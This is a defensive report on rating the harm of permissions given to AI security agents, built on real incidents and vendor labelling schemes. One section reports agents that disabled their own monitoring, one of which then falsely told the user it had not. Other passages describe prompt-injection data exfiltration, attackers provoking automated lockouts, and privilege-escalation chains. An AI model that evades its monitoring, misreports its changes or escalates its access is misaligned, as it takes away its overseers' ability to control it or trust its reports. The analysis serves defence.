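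The customers' own settings then turned the alerts into lockouts. Conditional access policies are rules an organisation sets about who may sign in and under what conditions, and a common rule refuses anyone whose risk is high. Microsoft's statement does not cover this step, but the evidence for it includes an administrator's report of error 53003, the code for a sign-in blocked by a conditional access policy. Office 365 for IT Pros describes a case in which Entra blocked the writer's own account but the organisation's sign-in metrics showed no conditional access blocks, so some other risk setting may have been responsible there. Either way, an organisation that responded to high risk by asking for a new password would have had much less disruption than one that refused the sign-in.

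At first, many administrators concluded that a new Microsoft feature for detecting leaked passwords had malfunctioned, because an application called MACE Credential Revocation had appeared in their directories shortly before the alerts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) attributes this theory to Microsoft, but the Microsoft statement it quotes does not mention MACE.

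The application does seem to have played some part. In the audit log at Office 365 for IT Pros, it appeared at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April, and at 05:01 it changed the date from which the writer's refresh tokens were valid. MACE may have been the program Microsoft used to invalidate the tokens, which would make both accounts partly right. However, Microsoft's statement dated the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, a day after the log entries, and this discrepancy remains unexplained.

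Microsoft did not say in its statement how many accounts were locked. One Reddit user reported around half a dozen, and the writer at Office 365 for IT Pros had one. These anecdotal reports cannot show what share of accounts Entra locked, either in a typical organisation or overall.

Once administrators knew what had happened, they could easily fix it by marking a user as safe or resetting the password. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros got back in through the self-service reset page. Petri advises checking when the risk rating last changed before clearing it, because some accounts' passwords might really have leaked. That check takes time, and the writer had seen no sign of a general problem on Microsoft's service health page. Microsoft's explanation doesn't involve an AI agent, but an agent with permission to mark accounts as compromised could cause the same kind of lockout. A row that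 listed this permission as only labelling would miss that harm.

A disabled account can take longer to restore where a company copies changes between a directory in the cloud and one on its own servers. ThreatDefence's *Solving AD-Synced Identity Containment Challenge* advises defenders to disable such an account in the directory on the company's servers, because otherwise the next synchronisation may re-enable it in the cloud. For the same reason, if someone later restores the account only in the cloud, synchronisation may disable it again. This arrangement is common. Huntress reports in *Closing the Gap* that more than 47 per cent of the identities in its customers' Microsoft 365 systems use it.

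### Two quarantined certificates

Quarantining a file moves it somewhere no program can use it. The harm depends on what needed the file, as a Defender update showed on 30 April 2026. Microsoft had added detections in response to reports of compromised certificates, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Defender false positive flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* (2026). Oomens (2026), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, relays an account that the detection logic was too broad and also flagged legitimate certificates.

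The legitimate certificates belonged to DigiCert, a company that verifies the identity of websites and software publishers. Windows trusts the certificates DigiCert issues because DigiCert's root certificates are on its trusted list. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* reports that Defender labelled two of these roots a "severe" threat and quarantined them. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, adds that some administrators found the certificates gone from their systems. Without them, a computer may show a warning for a genuine website or treat genuine software as untrusted.

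Counting the quarantined items would give only two per computer, which understates the harm just as counting one isolated DNS server does.

Microsoft fixed the fault the same way it had introduced it, through an update, and DigiCert said that the removed certificates should come back automatically once Defender had installed the fix. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026) reports that some users had reinstalled their operating systems because they believed they had an infection, and the fix could not recover the time they lost. The published explanations attribute the error to an over-broad detection, not to an AI agent.

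### The wiped devices at Stryker

A wipe erases a device, and no command reverses it. Companies use it mainly on lost or stolen laptops and phones. They send the wipe command from endpoint management software, such as Microsoft Intune, which controls settings and applications on all their devices from one place.

On 11 March 2026, attackers used Intune to wipe devices at Stryker, a US medical technology company with about 56,000 employees. The HIPAA Journal's *Stryker Cyberattack Has Impacted First Quarter Earnings* (2026) describes how they first took over an account with administrator rights on the company's Windows network and used it to create a Global Administrator, the most powerful kind of account in Microsoft's cloud.

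Krebs on Security (2026) first reported this method, relying on one anonymous source, but firmer evidence followed. A week after the attack, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) cited the Stryker case when it warned organisations about attackers misusing legitimate endpoint management software. Microsoft and Stryker both contributed to the alert. According to the HIPAA Journal's report on an amended Stryker filing with the US securities regulator, the company's investigation confirmed the abuse of Intune. None of these accounts attributes any part of the attack to AI.

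It is less clear whether the attackers used malware. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) repeatedly state that the company found none, whereas the US Justice Department (2026) called the incident a "destructive malware attack". Investigators did find a malicious file that ran commands and hid the attackers' activity, so the disagreement may be partly about whether to call that file malware. The attackers didn't need malware to wipe the devices, because erasing devices is an ordinary Intune function.

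Handala, the Iran-linked group that claimed the attack, put the number of affected systems and devices at more than 200,000. The HIPAA Journal gives almost 80,000 Windows devices, and Cybersecurity Dive refers only to thousands. The attackers had a reason to exaggerate, so the lower figures are safer. An unnamed employee told the *Irish Examiner* that staff with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had lost the contents of those phones too. If so, the damage extended to devices that Stryker did not own.

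The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and some hospitals had to reschedule operations that needed patient-specific implants. About three weeks later, at the start of April, Stryker announced that it was fully operational. *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance* (Newmarker, 2026) reports that the company's first-quarter results fell short of analysts' expectations because of the attack. The wiping alone cannot account for all of this, because Stryker also had to investigate intruders who had held its most powerful account.

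The attackers needed an administrator account to wipe devices. If a company lets its agent wipe any managed device, someone who can mislead the agent may not need one. The inherent availability rating for that permission is High. Even with a complete backup, staff would still have to set up tens of thousands of laptops again after a mass wipe.

### Blocked addresses and domains

Blocking an address or domain can stop services that the person who ordered the block never considered. Many unrelated websites may share one address at a cloud provider, and a domain that hosts one phishing page may also host a supplier's order form. When the page won't load, users tend to blame the supplier, which delays the search for the real cause. Firewall or DNS administrators can lift the block, but they may have to find it in several places first.

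Some hospitals made this kind of decision manually after the Stryker attack. Paramedics use Stryker's LIFENET service to send a patient's heart tracing to the hospital before they arrive. According to a memo reported by Krebs on Security, some hospitals had suspended their connections to LIFENET as a precaution. In the memo, Maryland's emergency medical services told ambulance crews who could not send a tracing to describe it over the radio instead.

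Stryker said the next day that LIFENET was working normally and that the attack had not affected it. The hospitals had little way of knowing this when they cut the connection, and their caution was defensible, but where crews lost the service, the precaution was the cause. An agent with permission to block domains could make the same choice without knowing that an ambulance crew depended on the connection, and it might not tell anyone to use the radio instead.

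### One update and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells EDR software and regularly sends its customers' computers small files that specify what the software should look for. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty one, which The Stack reports was meant to detect a technique that attackers had recently begun using. When computers loaded the file, the software tried to read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows crashed.

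CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites a Microsoft estimate that the file had by then crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of roughly 109,000 per minute. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled cancer operations and cash machines stopped working.

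Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. It helped much less with those already crashing and restarting in a loop, because they often failed before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start many of them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers restored many systems within hours. About 99 per cent of the Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the normal week-to-week variation in the number online as about 1 per cent, so the recovery was nearly complete by then.

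If we assume the average affected computer was offline for one day, the total is about 200 million host-hours, compared with 6,200 in the isolation example.

No AI agent took part, and a customer's agent could not have published CrowdStrike's file. The case shows what can happen when one party changes every computer at once without first trying the change on a few. Within a company, the nearest equivalent is permission to push a script, policy or software update to every managed device. That permission reaches only the company's own devices, but losing all of them at once could still stop the company's work.

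CrowdStrike's update also complicates the earlier rating for editing detection rules. The sample matrix rated that permission's effect on availability as moderate, on the assumption that the rules run on the log platform. If a product runs its detection content on endpoints, a bad file might stop those machines from working at all, and the rating should be High. The permission to edit rules on the log platform and the permission to edit them on endpoints may well have similar names.

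### Losing the means of recovery

All these outages get much worse if the people repairing them need something the action has disabled. The usual weak point is the directory, the system that checks passwords and decides who can use what. Many companies run Microsoft's Active Directory on servers called domain controllers. If an agent isolates the domain controllers, administrators may be unable to sign in to release them. Microsoft calls these servers "the backbone to an organization's daily operations", and its automatic containment treats critical assets differently from other devices.

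Backups often depend on the directory too. Fenix24, a firm that helps companies recover from ransomware, found that 94 per cent of its clients had tied their backup systems to Active Directory (Heaton, 2026, *Four in 800 recovered on time*). Restoring identity systems alone took about a fifth of the first two days of recovery, and 99.2 per cent of clients had no written plan for that step. Only 4 of more than 800 clients came close to their own recovery target of 24 to 48 hours, and only for part of the business.

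Fenix24 sells recovery services, and its clients are probably not typical companies. An agent's mistaken isolation should also take less time to repair than a ransomware attack, because it doesn't destroy or encrypt data. But the dependence on the directory would be the same.

Organisations prepare for a directory failure by keeping one or two emergency ("break-glass") accounts that are exempt from the normal sign-in rules. These accounts don't help if the agent's permission to disable accounts covers them too. An attacker who can choose which accounts the agent disables would start with these, because they aren't used day to day and nobody would notice. If every administrator were locked out, the organisation might have to ask its identity provider for help, and the provider would have to verify that the caller was not an attacker.

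An insider did something similar at the US company Messer North America in 2023, without any AI. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) reports that an engineer cut off administrators' access to the network and that the company received a demand for $750,000. Records in the case also describe plans to target thousands of computers. The engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison. Locking out the administrators first leaves nobody able to stop the rest of the attack.

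Responders also need a way to talk to each other. Stryker's staff used WhatsApp for news about when they could return to work. WhatsApp may be good enough for announcements, but it is a poor way to agree on which of several thousand computers are safe to reconnect, particularly if the attacker might be in the group.

A team can test each row for this problem by assuming that the agent has just carried out the worst version of the action, then asking which account, computer and network connection someone would use to reverse it. If the action could have disabled any of them, the row underestimates the time needed to undo it. A separate account that the agent cannot touch, on a laptop that its tools do not manage, would shorten the residual estimate considerably.

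### Provoking the defence

An attacker can sometimes cause an outage by triggering the target's own defences. In 2002, counter.spy described forged attacks that led a security product to block addresses its owner needed. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a research paper for the SANS Institute, applies the same idea to AI-driven response. The attacker behaves suspiciously enough for an automated system to become highly confident of an attack, and the system's containment then locks out the organisation.

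Enriquez tested this on Defender's automatic attack disruption, which belongs to the same family of features as automatic isolation. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), the test network had 18 users, and Enriquez simulated an intruder using several of their identities. Defender disabled all 18 accounts in Active Directory, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could then use the domain. Defender used an AI system to correlate alerts, but no language-model agent was involved.

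The network had only 18 accounts, and a larger one would probably not go down so completely. The attack also takes some effort, because the intruder must be able to act under several identities before the defence will respond. Someone with that much access could do other damage, but locking out the administrators makes sense for an intruder who wants to delay the response. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, warns that attackers can lock administrators out where a company has left such features unconfigured.

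A system that detects attacks accurately can still cause a harmful outage. Microsoft says that Defender isolates a device only at a confidence level kept at 99 per cent precision, so about 99 of every 100 devices it isolates are compromised. But in a test like Enriquez's, every verdict could be correct because an intruder really was using the accounts, and disabling them was still what the attacker wanted. Precision doesn't measure whether the response does more harm than the attack would have done.

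A security agent is vulnerable to the same trick, and a filter for prompt injection would not stop it. Suppose an attacker enters wrong passwords for 400 employees from an address that criminals have used before. The logs accurately show 400 suspicious sign-in attempts and contain no planted instructions. An agent might reasonably conclude that someone is attacking those accounts and disable them all, locking out 400 people even though the attacker never guessed a password.

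Even an appropriate response can cause disruption if people do not know where it came from. CSO Online describes an incident from Enriquez's paper in which an employee typed a password into a phishing site in spring 2025. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted sign-ins on several managed devices. The analysts did not realise that Defender had done this, so they took the restrictions for signs of an intruder spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. An agent's actions should therefore carry a label that analysts can see at once, or the SOC may investigate them as an attack.

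Microsoft declined to comment on Enriquez's paper, but it advises customers to keep automatic disruption switched on because even a few minutes' delay can be damaging. It says they can exclude chosen users, devices and addresses, and can reverse any action. Someone must still be able to sign in to reverse an action, so the accounts needed for this are the obvious ones to exclude. However, automatic disruption won't stop an intruder who takes over an excluded account. A company that excludes these accounts therefore needs a person to watch them closely, and it should keep the list short.

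## What harm can permissions do without causing an outage?

A security agent can do lasting damage while every computer and account keeps working. Some permissions expose information, and others let an attacker weaken the defences or gain permissions that nobody meant the agent to have. None of this prompts a call to the help desk, so a team that rates permissions by the outages they could cause will rate these too low.

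### What a read can expose

An agent with broad log search can see much more than evidence of attacks. Logs show which websites staff visit and who signs in at night. Web addresses in the logs sometimes contain session tokens, and anyone who copies a token may be able to act as the signed-in user until it expires. The log platform also shows which detection rules the defenders use, which servers send no logs, and which employee they are quietly investigating. An attacker could use this information to work out where their activity would go unnoticed.

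Mailboxes contain contracts, medical notes and salary disputes. They also contain password reset links and one-time sign-in codes, which give access to other systems. Someone who can read an employee's mail can sometimes request a password reset, use the link and take over the account.

File collection can expose sensitive data even though it usually fetches one file at a time. EDR products offer it so that analysts can examine suspicious programs, but it can also fetch a salary spreadsheet or the file where a browser saves passwords. On a domain controller, it might fetch the directory's database, from which an attacker may be able to recover passwords for the whole company.

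How much data a read permission covers usually matters more than what the permission is called. Suppose a company has 4,000 mailboxes and wants an agent to examine suspicious messages that staff report. The agent needs to read only the mailbox that receives those reports. If the company lets it read all mail because the mail system offers that option first, the worst case grows from exposing one mailbox to exposing all 4,000.

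### How the information gets out

The harm from a misdirected read depends on where the agent can send the result. If the agent can only write a report for an analyst who is already allowed to see the same logs, text planted by an outsider might make it search the wrong records, but the outsider learns nothing. If the agent can also send data out, the outsider can receive whatever the agent can read.

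An agent in a SOC can send data outside the organisation in several ways besides email. Customers or suppliers may be able to see its comments on a ticket. When it opens a web page, the site's owner receives the page's address, which can contain data. Agents also look up suspicious domains with outside services, and some upload suspicious files to public malware scanners, which may share them with other subscribers. These are ordinary steps in an investigation, so data can still get out after the agent's email access is removed. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns that a compromised agent could use its tools to take data out stealthily, and that a faulty tool could leak data without an attacker.

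For these reasons, a read-only permission can be the most harmful one in the matrix. Once an outsider has read data, nobody can make it secret again, whereas the last computer in the isolation example was back after ten hours.

A company may also struggle to find out what it lost. An agent might read thousands of records on a normal day, so a few hundred extra reads don't stand out. In an invented case from the same guidance, an attacker exploits the excessive privileges of an agent that handles purchasing, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. If the company with 4,000 mailboxes can't tell which ones an attacker saw, it may have to treat them all as exposed.

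### Blinding the defenders

Several permissions that SOCs might give an agent to reduce false alarms can also hide real attacks.

| Permission | What the defenders lose | What they can recover later |
|---|---|---|
| Close alerts | Notice of an attack that a tool has already detected | The alert, if the platform keeps closed ones |
| Add exclusions | Sight of a folder or program that the security software now ignores | Often nothing, because the software may not have recorded what happened there |
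| Edit detection rules | Alerts about whatever the rule used to match | Missed attacks, by running the old rule over stored logs |
| Allow known-bad files | The block that stopped a harmful program | The original block, but not whatever the program has already stolen or changed |
| Delete logs | The record of what has already happened | Only what another system has copied |

When someone switches off a rule, how much the team can recover depends on how soon it notices. Suppose a company keeps logs for 90 days. If the team notices after 60 days, it can run the rule over everything it missed, but after 120 days the logs from the first 30 days without the rule are gone.

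Disabling a rule can reduce alerts just as a quiet month would, so the SOC is likely to discover the problem late. An agent that wrongly closes alerts also shortens the queue, which a manager may mistake for good performance. The agencies give a similar hypothetical example in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they require restarts, so anyone measuring only availability would see an improvement.

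The FIPS 199 levels can also understate the harm of turning off detection rules. The company still performs its main functions well, so a team reading the levels literally on the day of the change would rate the effect Low. The team should instead consider what an attacker could do before anyone noticed, and rate the resulting financial loss and harm to people.

A permission's worst case excludes only harm that needs a second, unrelated failure. If someone rewrites a detection rule to hide a theft, the theft is related and belongs in the worst case. The sample matrix lists "none directly" under confidentiality for the permission to rewrite detection rules. The team should replace that entry with a rating for the theft, even though the integrity rating already makes the whole row High.

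A count of host-hours misses this kind of harm completely. Suppose an agent adds an exclusion that covers 6,000 computers and nobody notices for 30 days. No computer goes offline, so the outage measures zero. A more useful figure is the time during which the security software was partly blind:

6,000 computers × 30 days = 180,000 host-days

If a person reviewed all new exclusions every week, the longest gap would be seven days and the total would fall to 42,000. This figure measures exposure rather than damage, so the team can use it to compare two safeguards but shouldn't add it to the host-hours from an outage. A small figure doesn't rule out serious harm, because a single excluded computer might hold the customer database.

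### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

Agents may weaken safeguards without prompting from an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases from its own coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve their monitoring but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it.

During an earlier task, one agent was told not to send messages. It treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent was moving a program and removed its monitoring to make it match a reference version, then told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

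OpenAI suggested that its agents might have disabled their own safety monitors through "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes on too hard with its task. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation and was still investigating whether the models have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

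These are a company's accounts of its own systems, and a handful of cases can't show how often a security agent would do the same. But they weaken the argument that permission to change monitoring is safe as long as no hostile text reaches the agent. Both agents were doing coding jobs, and the ability to change the code or its settings was apparently enough. A team rating "edit code" or "edit configuration" should therefore check whether the files the agent can edit include anything that monitors it.

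The second agent's false answer shows why a team can't shorten its estimate of detection time by assuming the agent will report what it changed. The agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs, using several independent monitoring systems. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

### Permissions that lead to other permissions

Some permissions do little harm by themselves but let the holder gain further access. Running scripts on a computer may expose the keys stored there. Assigning a role to an account gives it every right that comes with the role. Adding a credential to an application lets whoever holds that credential act as the application. Similarly, resetting a person's password can let whoever has the new password act as that person.

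The rating of such a permission must be at least as high as the rating of everything it leads to. To work that out, a team can follow a simple procedure:

1. Start a list with the permission under review.
2. For everything on the list, write down each account, role, credential or machine that it would let an attacker take over.
3. Add every permission that comes with those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.
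5. For confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, take the highest rating on the list.

In symbols, if p is the permission under review and Rₖ is the list after k rounds:

R₀ = {p}

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ gain(Rₖ)

Here gain(Rₖ) means all the permissions that someone holding everything in Rₖ could obtain. It applies to the whole list at once because some routes need two permissions together. The procedure always ends because an organisation has a finite number of permissions and every round except the last adds at least one.

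Take an invented company whose agent may run scripts on one server, the one that runs its SOAR playbooks. The server holds no customer data, and if it stops for an hour, some routine jobs run late. On its own, the permission looks Low. An attacker who misleads the agent could then go further in four steps:

1. The script reads a key on the server. Playbooks use this key to manage applications in the identity platform, so the right to manage applications joins the list.
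2. That right covers adding a credential to any application. The attacker adds one to the application that the personnel department uses to set up new staff, and gains everything that application may do.
3. The personnel application may assign roles, because new managers receive theirs automatically. Role assignment joins the list.
4. The attacker assigns the most powerful administrator role to an account they control. The list now includes reading all mail, switching off detection rules and wiping devices.

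Another round adds nothing, so the permission is rated High for all three kinds of loss. A reviewer who looked only at the server would have rated it Low.

A general rule in Microsoft's guidance has a similar result. It puts any system that can manage privileged roles, or provide access to them, in the same protected group as the roles themselves. Its examples include automation runbooks, which are much like playbooks, and applications that hold highly privileged roles.

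The chain would fail at the fourth step if the personnel application could assign only ordinary staff roles. Microsoft has built similar limits into Entra. A Password Administrator can reset the passwords of ordinary users and holders of a few minor roles, but not those of a Global Administrator. Two roles intended for security work, Security Operator and Entra SOC Identity Responder, can't act on privileged accounts. An agent with only one of these roles couldn't disable a break-glass account that holds an administrator role. The inherent rating can reflect this limit because it is part of what the role allows.

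The list can only include routes that somebody thinks of, so a team can use a published catalogue as a checklist for step 2. *Privilege Escalation Findings*, part of the documentation for Cloudsplaining, a tool that checks permissions in Amazon's cloud, sorts known routes there into five groups. One covers permissions over other users, such as creating a new access key for somebody else's account. Others cover changes to access policies and routes that run through the cloud's own services.

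The list should also include what other agents can do. If a second agent acts on the first agent's output without checking it, an attacker who misleads the first may be able to use the second's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about this kind of trust between agents and recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges.

In a badly organised company, this procedure can rate nearly every permission High, which leaves the team no way to choose between them. The ratings are still accurate, and the team can make them more useful by writing in each row the chain that leads from the permission to the harm. Ten permissions may all be High because of one key on one server, and moving that key would lower all ten.

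### Permissions that are worse in pairs

Some permissions do more harm together than either does alone, even though neither leads to the other. For a security agent, the most important pair is permission to read private data and permission to send data out. The developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post from the project that maintains a common standard for connecting agents to tools, explains that an attacker who controls one piece of the untrusted content can get an agent with all three to read private data and send it out.

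A security agent in a SOC always reads untrusted content, so it meets all three conditions of the test if it can also read sensitive records and send data out.

Researchers have demonstrated such an attack by combining a malicious calendar event description with a tool for reading the calendar and another for running code on the user's computer. The attack relied mainly on running code, and according to the post, a single planted instruction could make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data. A permission to run scripts can by itself let an agent both read data and send it out, so a team that looks only for pairs of separate permissions could miss it.

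Other pairs of permissions let an agent do harm and hide it. An agent that can add exclusions and run scripts could exclude a folder from scanning and then start a harmful program from it. If an agent can close alerts, its use of any other permission that sets off alerts becomes harder to supervise.

A configuration check published by the monitoring company Datadog covers a third kind of pair. In Amazon's cloud, one permission lets its holder start a new virtual machine, and another, PassRole, lets them attach a role to it. An attacker who has both, with no limit on which roles they may attach, can start a machine with an administrator's role and use it to gain administrative access. Datadog rates the severity of this finding as Medium. Under the high-water mark, it would be High, because the worst case includes everything an administrator can do.

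Checking every combination of permissions takes a lot of work, since an agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. The team can reduce this work by labeling each permission by whether it reads private data, sends data out, hides activity or creates access. It then needs to closely examine only the combinations with different labels.

For each harmful combination, the team adds a row that names both permissions and gives their joint rating. For example, mailbox search might be rated Moderate as long as its results stay with analysts, and opening outside web pages might be rated Low, but the two together would be rated High for confidentiality. The row also shows that removing either permission would help. Giving the two permissions to separate agents helps only if the agent that searches mail can't pass its findings to the one that opens web pages.

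### AWS access levels

Rating every permission by hand is slow, and several vendors already attach risk-related labels to theirs. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* describes five levels. "List" covers seeing that something exists, "Read" covers seeing its contents, and "Tagging" covers changing only its tags. "Write" covers creating, deleting or modifying things. "Permissions management" covers most actions that control who has access, and AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor policies that include it.

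The levels are useful for a first sort of permissions. A team can quickly see whether an agent that should only investigate has any Write permissions, and the Permissions management level includes many of the actions that lead to further access.

Write, however, covers both trivial and severe actions. In the AWS reference for CloudTrail, the service that records what people and programs do in an AWS account, creating a dashboard and stopping the recording are both Write. AWS does distinguish between them in its sample guardrails, which would reserve StopLogging, which stops the recording, and DeleteTrail, which deletes its configuration, for break-glass roles belonging to the people who own the logging. AWS's *StopLogging* documentation adds that most customers don't need the action, since they can update a trail without stopping it.

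The label also isn't applied to some permissions that can lead to further access. The AWS reference for Systems Manager classifies SendCommand, which runs commands on machines, as only Write, the same as creating a work item for the operations team. PassRole, half of Datadog's dangerous pair, is also Write. GetParameter is Read, although the stored settings it returns can include passwords. The definition of Permissions management excludes network controls such as security groups, so a permission that could expose a database to the internet wouldn't carry the strongest label.

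The levels aren't always consistent between services. PutResourcePolicy attaches an access policy to a resource. Systems Manager lists it under both Permissions management and Write, while CloudTrail lists it under Write alone. A team that searched only for the stronger label, Permissions management, would find the Systems Manager action and miss the CloudTrail one. The levels can still serve their purpose, which is to summarise what a policy allows, but they describe the type of action, and the harm depends on what the action affects.

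### Microsoft Entra's privileged label

Microsoft's "privileged" label, which it still describes as a preview, comes closer to measuring harm. In Entra, a permission is privileged if its holder can use it to delegate management of the directory to others, change credentials or sign-in policies, or access restricted data. Any role that includes such a permission is also privileged. The label therefore covers many permissions that can be used to gain others, and some that are read-only.

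Microsoft Entra ID's "privileged" label has only one grade. *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID* (Owens, Rowland et al., 2025) counted 28 built-in roles with the label. They include Security Reader, which can view security information, and Global Administrator, which can do almost anything. A team that treated both as equally dangerous would either deny an agent useful evidence or guard the most powerful role too loosely.

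The 28 labeled roles leave out some powerful ones, including Exchange Administrator, which controls the company's mail system, and SharePoint Administrator, which controls its shared documents. Owens and colleagues compared the labeled roles with two other sets of roles for which Microsoft requires or applies stronger sign-in checks. The three sets together contained 33 roles, but no single set contained them all. The label only marks a role. An administrator has to set up a separate feature, called protected actions, to make Entra require extra proof of identity before someone performs an action.

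Owens and colleagues, who work for the security consultancy TrustedSec, proposed three tiers instead. The top tier contains roles that control the Entra directory itself, plus any role with a built-in route to that control. The second tier contains roles that can reach that control only through a common misconfiguration, and roles that control a major service such as mail. Security Reader is in the third tier. This ordering is closer to a harm rating because it takes into account what further control someone could gain from a role.

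A general model still can't account for how a particular company has arranged its systems. Owens and colleagues debated whether the role that administers Intune, the device management software used against Stryker, belongs in the top tier. They put it in the second tier and recommended that companies not use Intune to manage the computers reserved for their most powerful administrators. If a company does so anyway, someone who controls Intune also controls those computers, and the researchers accept that the company may need to adjust the tier. The step-by-step procedure would reveal this route because it starts from the company's own machines. It would also rate the role High for availability regardless of tier, since Intune can wipe every device.

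### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

Since March 2025, a server that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol has been able to attach four hints to each tool. The read-only hint means the tool changes nothing, and the destructive hint means its changes may remove or overwrite something rather than only add to it. The other two indicate whether repeating a call has any further effect and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. The client, which is the program that runs the agent, can use the hints to decide when to ask a person for confirmation.

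The defaults are sensibly cautious. The client should assume that a tool without hints can change things, that the changes may be destructive, and that the tool reaches outside systems. But according to the Model Context Protocol post, many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

The post advises developers to mark additive operations as not destructive. In security tools, additive operations include adding an exclusion, a credential, a role assignment or an entry to the list of allowed files. A developer who followed the advice exactly could therefore mark some of the most dangerous permissions in a SOC as not destructive.

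The read-only hint can make a harmful read look safe. Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, documentation from a sales software company, describes read-only tools as "safe to auto-approve". That may be reasonable for one sales system, but a tool that searches every mailbox is also read-only. Outreach also gives all its tools the outside-world hint because they all contact its own servers, so the hint can't show which tools could send data to a stranger.

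The hints are also reliable only if whoever runs the server is honest, since a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. The project tells clients not to rely on hints from untrusted servers, and it recommends network controls or sandboxing where a company needs a guarantee. Hints on one tool also can't describe its risk in combination with others. In the post's example, the risk of an email search tool depends on what other tools the agent has.

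In March 2026, contributors had five open proposals for new hints or related features, including trust and sensitivity labels that GitHub and OpenAI staff had drafted together. With such labels, a client could treat a session as tainted once the agent had read outside text and require more approvals from then on. Almost the first log entry a security agent read would taint its session, so the client would require approval for nearly every sensitive action. Researchers have also built systems that label tools in more detail.

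The table below applies the three sets of definitions to permissions a security agent might hold. The results follow from the wording of the definitions; the vendors did not assign them.

| Permission | AWS level | Privileged under Entra's definition? | Model Context Protocol hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search every mailbox | Read | Yes, if mail counts as restricted data | Read-only |
| Add an exclusion | Write | No | Makes changes, not destructive |
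| Delete logs | Write | No | Destructive |
| Assign a role | Permissions management | Yes | Makes changes, not destructive |
| Run a script on a server | Write | No, unless the script can reach credentials | Depends on the script, so the cautious default applies |

A team can use a strong label as a reason to run the step-by-step procedure on a permission first. A mild or missing label shouldn't lower a rating. All five permissions in the table could be rated High at some companies, but no single set of labels would have picked out more than two or three of them.

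## How do harm ratings decide what an agent may hold?

A High rating shows how much damage a permission could do, but not whether an agent should hold it. A company could reasonably let an agent isolate laptops but not edit detection rules, although both permissions are rated High. Practitioners and government agencies have published several ways to decide which permissions to grant based on their potential harm. All of this is advice, and none of it comes with a trial comparing organisations that followed it with those that did not. The most important check is whether the reasoning still works when an attacker picks the targets.

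### Benefit against regret

The oldest is *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018), a short paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory for teams adopting playbook automation. The laboratory had noticed that many organisations required staff approval for their own automated responses, yet let antivirus software take the same actions without knowing how it reached its decisions.

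The laboratory recommends asking when, rather than whether, to automate an action. A team sorts each case by how much the action would help and how much the organisation might regret it.

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Automate, as most organisations already do: remove malware, lock accounts after repeated failed sign-ins | Automate only with oversight: patch a software flaw, deal with a compromised website that the business depends on |
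| Low benefit | The best place to add automation: block a suspect address that nobody in the company has ever contacted | Investigate further before doing anything automatically |

The advice on low-benefit, low-regret actions applies well to agents. A team can block an address that nobody uses without being sure it is malicious. Similarly, a company can let an agent use a harmless permission even if the agent is often wrong.

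Account locking is harder to classify. It is a low-regret action when the failed sign-ins come from someone trying to break into the account. But an attacker can also enter wrong passwords on purpose to lock people out, as in the earlier example of 400 employees. A team using this matrix to set an agent's permissions should measure regret by the worst case, which would move account locking to the high-regret side.

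### G8TED's outcomes and risk reasons

*G8TED Framework* (Kapoor, 2025) moves the decision to the moment when an agent or playbook proposes a change. For each proposal, a policy returns one of four outcomes: allow, require approval, deny, or "shadow only", which records the proposal without carrying it out.

The outcome depends on 14 standard labels, called risk reasons, that describe why an action is risky at that moment. Some concern the target, such as a privileged account or a large number of mailboxes. Others apply when the evidence is incomplete or doesn't show who was responsible. A few describe the circumstances, such as a legal duty to preserve the data or an incident team that has already taken charge.

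Kapoor's starter policy gives default outcomes for seven of the labels. An action that affects many targets or a privileged one needs approval. If evidence is missing, or the agent cannot justify its steps, the action stays in shadow. An action that might breach a legal hold is either denied or approved with an explicit exception. Kapoor recommends running everything in shadow at first, then automating low-risk, reversible actions.

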